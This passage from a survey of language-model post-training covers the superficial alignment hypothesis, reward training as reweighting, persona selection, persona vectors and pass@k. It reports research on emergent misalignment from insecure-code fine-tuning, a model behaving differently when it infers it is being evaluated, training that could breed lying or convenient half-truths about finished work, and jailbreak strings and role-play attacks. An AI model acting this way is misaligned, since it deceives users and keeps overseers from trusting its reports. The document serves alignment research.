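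Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of commercial chatbots on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The researchers also graded 20 answers to requests unlike anything in the fine-tuning set, and rated 45% excellent and 20% failures. None of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained a conversation with more than one exchange. LIMA could still hold such conversations, and became much better at them when 30 were added to the examples.

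The result is striking for so little data, but the test made the hypothesis easier to support. The prompts were mostly open-ended requests, such as for advice or a recipe, and the workers judged which answer they liked. Format and tone matter more there than in almost any other use of a model. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn a format from few examples. It is weaker evidence that pretraining supplied everything else, because testing that requires a comparison with the base model.

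### What base models can already produce

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a chat model with its base model one token at a time. They gave the base model a question and the chat model's answer up to each point, then recorded how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. With the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens that differed most were largely matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the facts in an answer mostly came from tokens on which the models agreed.

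This method makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues text that the chat model has started. Counting tokens also weights them all equally, though a single token can decide whether an answer is right.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues adjusted only a base model's last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, to imitate the chat model. On Llama 2, this reproduced all of the chat model's improvement on two tests of harmful and toxic output, 78% on a test of truthfulness, and an average of 58% on school mathematics problems. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the adjusted model laid out every step correctly but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model wrote 694. The two totals differ by one digit, so the error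 would add very little to a count of shifted tokens.

Lin and colleagues also tried to make a base model act as an assistant using only a prompt. Their prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and contains some general rules and three sample answers in a friendly, well-organised style. Other language models graded the answers to 1,000 requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest Llama 2 averaged 4.74 with this prompt and 3.33 with a bare question-and-answer template, while Meta's chat version of the same model averaged 4.67. Lin and colleagues didn't recommend the prompt as a general replacement for fine-tuning, which they thought might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

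Other tests were less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, gave the same prompt to more base models and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 out of 10, compared with 8.99 for the released model. Most of the gap came from the follow-up questions, where the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. This was partly because the prompt's sample conversations ended after one answer. When the team extended them, the follow-up score of a small Llama 3.1 model rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the fine-tuned version's 7.73.

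*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the words in a prompted base model's answers with those in a chat model's, because a grader's score doesn't show whether the two models give the same answers or merely answers of similar quality. It measured the similarity of two answers as the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two answers from Llama 2's chat model to the same open-ended question had an average similarity of 0.34. With the right prompt, the base model's answers were almost as similar to the chat model's, at 0.33. On a set of controversial questions, the chat model's answers had a similarity of 0.36 to each other, and the prompted base model's answers had a similarity of 0.31 to the chat model's.

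The comparison favoured the base model in two ways. Lake and colleagues used the closest of five samples, and the most successful prompts included a summary of the answer the model was supposed to match. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can write such an answer when given a rough outline of the content, but not that it would produce the same content without one.

Their study also complicates the idea that fine-tuning selects one kind of response. When asked a controversial question, the base model usually argued for either yes or no, and different samples took different sides. The chat model usually gave both sides in one long answer. The base model content that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. Fine-tuning therefore kept most of the useful content but combined it in a form the base model seldom produced on its own.

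### Why reward training reweights existing behaviour

There is also a mathematical reason to expect selection, at least from one common form of reinforcement learning. Developers who use RLHF often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability after training, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

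$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as training favours responses that the starting model rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

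To find the best possible $q$, define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever total $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $q = q^*$. The ideal result of training is therefore the starting model with its probabilities reweighted.

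Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the formula to work out when a rare behaviour overtakes a common one. If $Z(x)$ cancels, the odds of response $a$ against response $b$ become

$$\frac{q^*(a \mid x)}{q^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{p_0(a \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,a) - R(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Any particular page of text has a tiny probability, but the same equation holds for groups of responses that earn equal rewards. Suppose every correct solution to a problem earns 1 and every other response earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a correct solution by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 485 million.

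| Probability of a correct solution before training | After ideal training, $\beta = 0.1$ | After ideal training, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 33% |

In the first row, a model that solved a problem once in a thousand attempts would now solve it nearly every time, so a large jump in a benchmark score needn't mean that a model has acquired a new ability. In the last row, the same reward has little effect on a behaviour that was almost absent.

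But the last column shows that the formula sets no fixed limit, because a weaker penalty can make even a one-in-a-billion behaviour common. Only a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, and language models give every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. The practical obstacle is sampling, because training can only reward responses that it draws, and a run that draws a million responses has about a 99.9% chance of never drawing a one-in-a-billion success. For this reason Li and Liu define a model's reach by its accessible support, the behaviours it can produce within a feasible budget of samples and search.

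The argument is also weaker for supervised fine-tuning. One can describe any set of demonstrations as a reweighting of the base model by choosing a hypothetical reward to fit the formula. This works whether or not the base model could have produced the demonstrations itself, so it can't show whether training selected an ability or added one.

Even for reinforcement learning, real training only approximates the ideal result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that developers can limit drift by stopping early instead of using an explicit penalty, and that the exact result probably doesn't hold in that case. It treats the formula as suggestive of what happens in practice, which seems about right.

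### Reward training as conditioning

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the factor $\exp(R/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. On this reading, reward training conditions the model, much as a prompt does.

Reward training can imitate a prompt such as "Mary had a little" by giving an enormous reward to any text that starts with those words. It can also impose conditions that no fixed string of words expresses, such as that the text never describes violence, or that readers will judge its mood to be positive. In principle, it can produce any shift in probability among the responses that the starting model could already give, but it can't add new ones. Some of these shifts can't be achieved in practice. Developers could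 reward a model for opening its response with the prime factors of a huge number, but the model would almost never produce them by chance, so there would be almost nothing to reinforce.

A developer can know the reward without knowing everything about the condition it imposes. Suppose developers reward text with a positive mood. The model could learn to write as if people were mostly content, or as if they were afraid to complain. Both would earn the reward on the training prompts, but the first would make stories about strangers helping each other more likely, and the second might make them rarer. The formula doesn't determine which the model learns, because it gives the best distribution for each prompt separately. The model's behaviour on prompts outside training depends on how the network generalises, which leaves the selection view with the same underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues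 found in classifiers. On the character view, the model generalises by adopting a persona that would give the rewarded answers.

### Performance keeps rising with more data

The superficial alignment hypothesis faced a more direct challenge from tests with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

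$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 4, doubling a model's accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. The curve fitted the results up to the several thousand examples that the team used, though it can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined the wrong answers to see what improved. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the team added data, and they tracked the total number of mistakes more closely than formatting errors did.

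In one comparison, the team trained one copy of a small Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. The team then had GPT-4o judge the same answers using the LIMA study's instructions. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. Because it so often preferred a pleasant wrong answer to a plain correct one, its judgements are poor evidence that 1,000 examples are enough. LIMA's own results came mainly from human judges on different questions, but Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 largely agreed with those judges.

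The hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues stated it is hard to reconcile with these results if "alignment" covers training for mathematics. The broader selection view is compatible with them, because additional examples might make a model use an ability it already had more consistently, rather than teach it to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found that a base model that started ahead stayed ahead at every amount of data, so pretraining had evidently determined much of what the examples could achieve.

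Knowledge of recent events is a clearer exception. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 news items from after March 2023, when the Llama 3 model's pretraining data ended. They found that a model already trained in multi-step reasoning used the new facts better than the base model did. Fine-tuning must have added these facts, since the pretraining data didn't contain them, but the ability to reason with them may already have been there.

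### The hypothesis restated as program length

This disagreement arises partly because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" precisely. Raghavendra and colleagues, and the researcher Nathan Lambert in a 2025 critique, took the hypothesis to predict that performance would level off after a few examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues responded in a 2026 paper, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, with a definition that doesn't depend on the number of examples.

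They start with a task $T$, which consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The task's complexity at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest computer program that scores at least that well:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

A program that solved 70% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to parse English and work out the steps. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program for the task when the program can use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its length. A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to the task if this length is at most $b$ bits. The restated hypothesis is that a pretrained model needs only a short program to perform well on many useful tasks that are complex in themselves.

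No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths, so the team built programs whose lengths serve as upper limits. Some contained a prompt, others a small set of training examples, and others extra weights to attach to the model. The prompts and examples took up little space because the team used the model to help compress them. For most experiments, the team used versions of the models saved at the end of their first training stage, which reduces the worry that midtraining had already taught them to follow instructions.

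Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for the largest, an Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights, to solve 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, it solved 78.4%, and much longer programs improved on that only slightly. A 545-byte program seems too short to give a model the ability to do arithmetic and understand what it reads, but it could easily make the model work through a problem and state the answer in the expected form.

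The smaller models needed longer programs. The team's best score with the pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the space needed to store all the model's weights at 16 bits each, so the program was not short in any useful sense.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared different stages of training. With random weights, the best score they could get from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on GSM8K was 1.1%. With pretrained weights it was 67.6%, but that took a program of about 5 million bits. The post-trained version came close to its own best score with around 10,000 bits. Post-training had shortened the program needed to reach the good performance that pretraining had already made possible. However, the post-training data for these models included the GSM8K training problems, which could explain part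 of the drop in program length.

Post-training also raised the best score, in SmolLM3's case from 58.4% to 82.8%. The lower figure is the best that the team's methods achieved with the pretrained model, not the highest score possible, so the increase doesn't prove that post-training created something that pretraining lacked. For example, a 6-gigabyte program containing the post-trained weights would also score 82.8% from the pretrained starting point.

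A more serious weakness for the selection view is that the definition counts the length of a program but not the computation it performs. A short program could contain the rules of a game and instructions to practise for a billion rounds. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level in this way, starting from random weights, and its ability came from the practice. Similarly, a short program that ran reinforcement learning on a pretrained model might create an ability that the model didn't have. The restated hypothesis tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the task be complex without the model, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede that they can't measure this. The 545-byte result is more convincing than the definition alone would make it, because the shortest programs mostly just added a prompt and left the weights unchanged.

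This version of the hypothesis leaves out several claims that critics had attacked. It no longer implies that a few examples bring a model to its best performance, since very high scores may require long programs. It allows that post-training may change more than style and format, and that pretraining may help little on some tasks. It also sets no threshold for a short program or a good enough score, so researchers can report how adaptable a model is to a task but can't say that the hypothesis as a whole has failed.

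Program length also measures only the amount of information needed to reach a given score on a given task. Two 151-kilobyte programs could make a model equally good at mathematics, while one leaves it candid and the other evasive when a user asks about something else.

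## The view that steering selects a character

Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model in February 2026. According to this view, one language model is candid and another evasive because each has learned to play a different character.

On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real and fictional people and AI systems, because predicting text about them well requires some representation of what each one wants and knows. For example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Post-training then refines one of the characters the model can simulate, the Assistant, and the model writes as the Assistant when it responds to users. One can therefore predict how an AI product will behave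 in an unfamiliar situation by asking what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues credit this idea to others, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus (both 2022), Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025).

"Selection" is a slightly misleading name. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and each conversation narrows it further. The Assistant can also acquire skills that no character in the corpus had, such as the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call outside tools. It doesn't have to come from a single source either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes it as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, and these fragments might give it values that nobody intended.

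Some odd answers from AI assistants fit this view. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. It's hard to see why developers would have trained for either answer, but both are natural for a model that builds its Assistant largely out of human characters.

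### How one example changes the character

The character view adds what the formula for reward training lacks, a link between one prompt and another. Let $P(c)$ be the probability that the Assistant is character $c$. The probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c).$$

Training on an example $(x, y)$ raises the probability of characters who would have given that response, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

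$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\, P(y \mid x, c')}.$$

The response to every prompt depends on the same probabilities over characters, so the update also affects responses to prompts unrelated to $x$.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on ordinary coding requests, each paired with a response that contains a security hole nobody asked for. The table tracks three candidate characters across two such examples, using invented numbers.

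| Candidate character | Before training | Chance of writing the flawed code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 97% | 1% | 58% | 3% |
| Careless | 2% | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 30% | 89% |

If the malicious character gives harmful marriage advice 40% of the time and the others never do, the rate of such advice rises from 0.4% to 36%, although no training example mentioned marriage. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harm like this that follows narrow training. If the user had explicitly requested insecure code, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often, so their probabilities would hardly have changed. A countermeasure called inoculation prompting is based on this idea.

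Developers can also use the rule to choose training responses. An assistant that has to keep its instructions confidential could reply that it has no instructions or that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the secret, but only a character willing to lie would deny having instructions. Marks and colleagues therefore expect training on the denial to make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

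The view's weak point is that nobody has measured the probabilities. If careless coders made up 20% of the starting mixture and wrote the flawed code half the time, two examples would make the Assistant about 95% likely to be careless, and the same rule would predict a sloppy model instead of a malicious one. Unless researchers commit to such numbers before they run an experiment, the rule can fit very different results.

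### Shared features and persona vectors

Some evidence that steering selects an existing character comes from similarities between how a model represents the Assistant and how it represents characters in stories. These representations would not have to be similar if post-training had built the Assistant from scratch. Researchers can compare them using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which are active on a recognisable kind of text. Marks and colleagues report that one feature that is active when Claude Opus 4.5 withholds information is also active on stories about people who conceal their thoughts.

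Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version too, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotion as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models. Marks and colleagues concede that features inherited from human text may be easier for researchers to recognise, so these methods could miss some of what post-training adds.

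Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, make it possible to measure a trait and to change it. To obtain a vector for "evil", researchers prompt a model to answer a set of questions as an evil character and again as a harmless one. They keep the answers that clearly show the intended trait, average the activations over each group, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

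Adding a multiple of the vector $v$ to the model's activations while it writes makes its answers more evil. Prompts and training data that change this trait also shift the activations along $v$, which suggests that prompting and fine-tuning select from the same set of characters.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when persona vectors appear, using 17 snapshots from the pretraining of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the text. Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, though a vector for humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early snapshots could still steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the final version was only about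 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). The experiment shows that these directions still work after post-training, but not whether post-training made the Assistant by moving the model along them.

The best evidence about the Assistant itself comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and computed a vector for each role. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators and analysts, and the default Assistant was close to the professional end. When the team pushed base models towards the Assistant end, their completions of sentences such as "My job is to" more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The Assistant therefore seems to have inherited much from human characters of that sort.

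A conversation can also move a model away from the Assistant. In simulated chats about coding, the activations stayed near the Assistant end, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona. Keeping the activations above a set level cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

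### Blocking a character during training

Steering with a vector shows that the vector can cause a behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning works through it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether it does, using a Qwen2.5 chat model with 14 billion weights, by identifying the relevant directions before harmful training and blocking them during that training.

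To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Answers about medicine, finance, sport and code each gave a subspace of four directions, out of a possible 5,120. The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, so the model represented a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in much the same way.

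After normal fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. The persona subspace partly overlapped with the Assistant direction that Lu and colleagues described, so Nadaf repeated the experiment, removing only the part that did not overlap, and again found no misaligned answers. Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers rose with each increase in dose, up to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size produced none.

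This is the most direct evidence for the character view, because Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance and intervened on it in both directions. But removing it also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the domain it was trained on, so the removal may have prevented the model from playing any bad character, rather than only keeping a narrow lesson from spreading. The random subspace may also have carried much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace. The directions came from a chat model, so they could be a product of its earlier post-training rather than of pretraining.

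Another of Nadaf's results fits the view badly. Models trained on insecure code presented as material for a security course gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the same code without this framing. If the view were right, the framing should have reduced misalignment, because writing insecure code for a course is poor evidence of malice. Nadaf did find a small difference in the predicted direction in the first step of training, but it didn't show up in the models' answers.

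### Learning a character from a description

If training examples are evidence about a character, a plain description should be evidence too. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. According to one description, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, but the training data contained no example of it doing so. The test prompt contained the chatbot's name and an ordinary question in English.

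When trained on 300 copies of each description, the model scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, which the team attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description it scored 17%, compared with 2% for the untrained model. The best model scored 9% when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, which required combining two facts from different documents. The model did respond in German when told to respond as Pangolin, which is how Marks and colleagues summarise the study. However, the average score across the tasks shows how unreliable the effect was in the models of 2023, though larger models did better.

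In a follow-up experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive tone and a further 10 for writing in German. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, a copy already trained on documents describing Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while a copy whose documents left Pangolin out never received the larger reward. The descriptions had made German responses likely enough for training to sample and reinforce them.

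Later work has trained models on descriptions of themselves rather than of invented chatbots. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code only during evaluation. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants also absorb traits from human characters who resemble them in third-person stories.

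### Behaviour that fits no character

AI assistants sometimes behave in ways that don't seem to fit any character. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and corrected its answer. Models with advanced mathematical ability have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

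Marks and colleagues call such cases "complicating evidence" and reply that an author of limited ability can write a character badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have the fact wrong. Only text with a purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message to readers, would count against their view.

The reply is convincing for arithmetic errors, but it makes the view hard to refute, since poor writing could explain almost any strange output. A better test would look for competent, systematic behaviour that doesn't come from the Assistant.

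Marks and colleagues describe one candidate. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin toss. Heads meant the user would ask for a probability exercise, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across many pairs of tasks, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside the Assistant's own turns.

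One explanation is that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters, and another is that the network itself has acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles the matter, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral engine and every goal belongs to a character. At the other, it is an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask while pursuing its own aims. Researchers nickname this agent the "shoggoth", after a fictional monster.

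Intermediate cases are also possible. If developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to play a liar. It could instead play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, for most questions and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever a user mentions those Olympics. The product as a whole would then deceive the user even though neither character lies, and a developer who examined only the honesty of Alice and Bob would miss the deception.

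### Damage to the repertoire

There is evidence that harmful fine-tuning does more than select a different character, which would leave the others intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four large models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora.

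Training on insecure code made the characters' answers more extreme and less consistent. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Averaged over the four models, the measure of consistency across ten answers to the same question fell by 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code. Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so the models had not become worse at everything.

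They also checked whether the insecure models answered like villains. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure models, answering without a role, rated nearly everything highly, including care and fairness. The switch to a malicious character in the worked example can't explain that pattern on its own.

Costa and Vicente argue that training can both shift the Assistant towards a darker character and degrade the model's ability to keep characters apart. Their evidence for the degradation is stronger in the model's behaviour than in its activations. In the one model they examined internally, the character prompts produced less varied activations after training on insecure code, but the difference from training on secure code was only about half a percentage point, averaged over all layers. Training on secure code also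 had a large effect on behaviour, which suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from narrow fine-tuning of any kind. Even so, asking what the Assistant would do only helps a developer if the Assistant is consistent enough for the question to have an answer.

### Heavier reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters to remain central. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and simulating people, which the model can already do, is an easy way to fit training data made up of conversations. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of producing new limbs.

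Both reasons could weaken as reinforcement learning grows. AlphaZero had no human player to imitate, which shows that training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Adapting a human character might no longer be the easiest solution for a language model trained long enough on tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. Marks and colleagues report an impression, not a measurement, that their model did not become a worse predictor during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

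Training could also distort the Assistant gradually without replacing it. If training keeps rewarding a model for reports that make its work look finished, the Assistant might keep the label "honest" while the meaning of the word expands to include convenient half-truths. It would then become harder to predict the Assistant's behaviour by asking what an honest person would do.

Researchers can check this with persona vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that, in an Olmo 3 model, vectors from pretraining still worked after RLVR, which changed the traits much less than the preference training (DPO) before it. But the model was small, and the result may not hold for the much larger reinforcement learning runs of leading developers. Outsiders can't repeat the test on those developers' models because it requires the weights from each training stage.

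The character view would fail if training gave the network aims that belong to no character, because then fully understanding the Assistant would not be enough to predict what the system does. New abilities alone would not refute the view, since a character can learn new skills.

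## The view that post-training can build new abilities

Whether post-training can add skills is a separate dispute. Supporters of the creation view think enough further training can make a model do things it could not do in practice after pretraining. They often cite AlphaZero, but AlphaZero started from random weights, while a language model starts post-training with everything it learned in pretraining. When its scores rise after reinforcement learning, it may only be producing more often what it could already produce occasionally. Supporting the creation view therefore requires testing what the model could do beforehand.

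### What counts as out of reach

If an ability counted as new only when the pretrained model gave the behaviour a probability of zero, no training could ever create one, whatever the experiments found. Language models compute probabilities with a function called softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Even a model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given 300-token solution with probability $10^{-1500}$.

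Li and Liu therefore ask whether a behaviour lies in the model's accessible support, meaning that the model can produce it within a feasible budget. They call training elicitation if it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the accessible support. Whether a behaviour is accessible depends on the budget and the sampling method as well as the model. A solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts may be accessible to a company that can check a million attempts but not to a user who makes one.

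Li and Liu describe four regimes. In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling and many training examples show it, as when developers teach a fixed answer format. *Tail reweighting* applies to behaviour that is rare but appears with enough sampling. For example, a reward could make a correct solution common when it previously appeared once in 500 attempts.

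*Barrier-crossing discovery* concerns behaviour that depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, such as a long program that works only once every part is in place. Sampling additional complete attempts rarely helps, but keeping promising partial solutions during search, rewarding useful steps, or using tools that bring in outside information might. In the *unsupported* regime, neither the demonstrations nor the model's own attempts contain the behaviour, so ordinary training has no examples of it to use until developers add new data or change the model.

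A tail and a barrier differ in degree, because a solution that needs many unlikely steps is itself unlikely. Li and Liu present accessible support as a way to diagnose what training did, but they don't offer a single way to measure accessible support. In practice, researchers usually sample a model many times and count the problems it solves.

### Giving the base model more attempts

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

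$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare open models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Results in programming and visual reasoning were similar. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of the team's training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

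Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 by concentrating a model's attempts on fewer kinds of solution. Suppose a base model solves an algebra problem in 10% of attempts and a geometry problem in 2%. If training raises the algebra success rate to 90% and lowers the geometry rate to zero, average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models reasoned in new ways. For two problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the base model's own most typical solutions. Two problems are a very small sample, but the team also found that the base model could solve nearly all of the AIME problems that the trained model could solve.

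The KL penalty in the formula behind the selection view doesn't explain this limit, because the team left it out of its own runs. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 during training helped only slightly.

These results are strong evidence that the methods used on open models in 2025 mostly reweighted solutions the base model could already produce. They are weaker evidence about much larger training runs, or about tasks the base model fails no matter how many times it is sampled. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning.

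### When lucky guesses count

Pass@k can also overstate what a base model can do, because it usually counts a correct final answer however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

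When models get several attempts at each question, guessing can bias a comparison in favour of the base model. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, and extra attempts don't help a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

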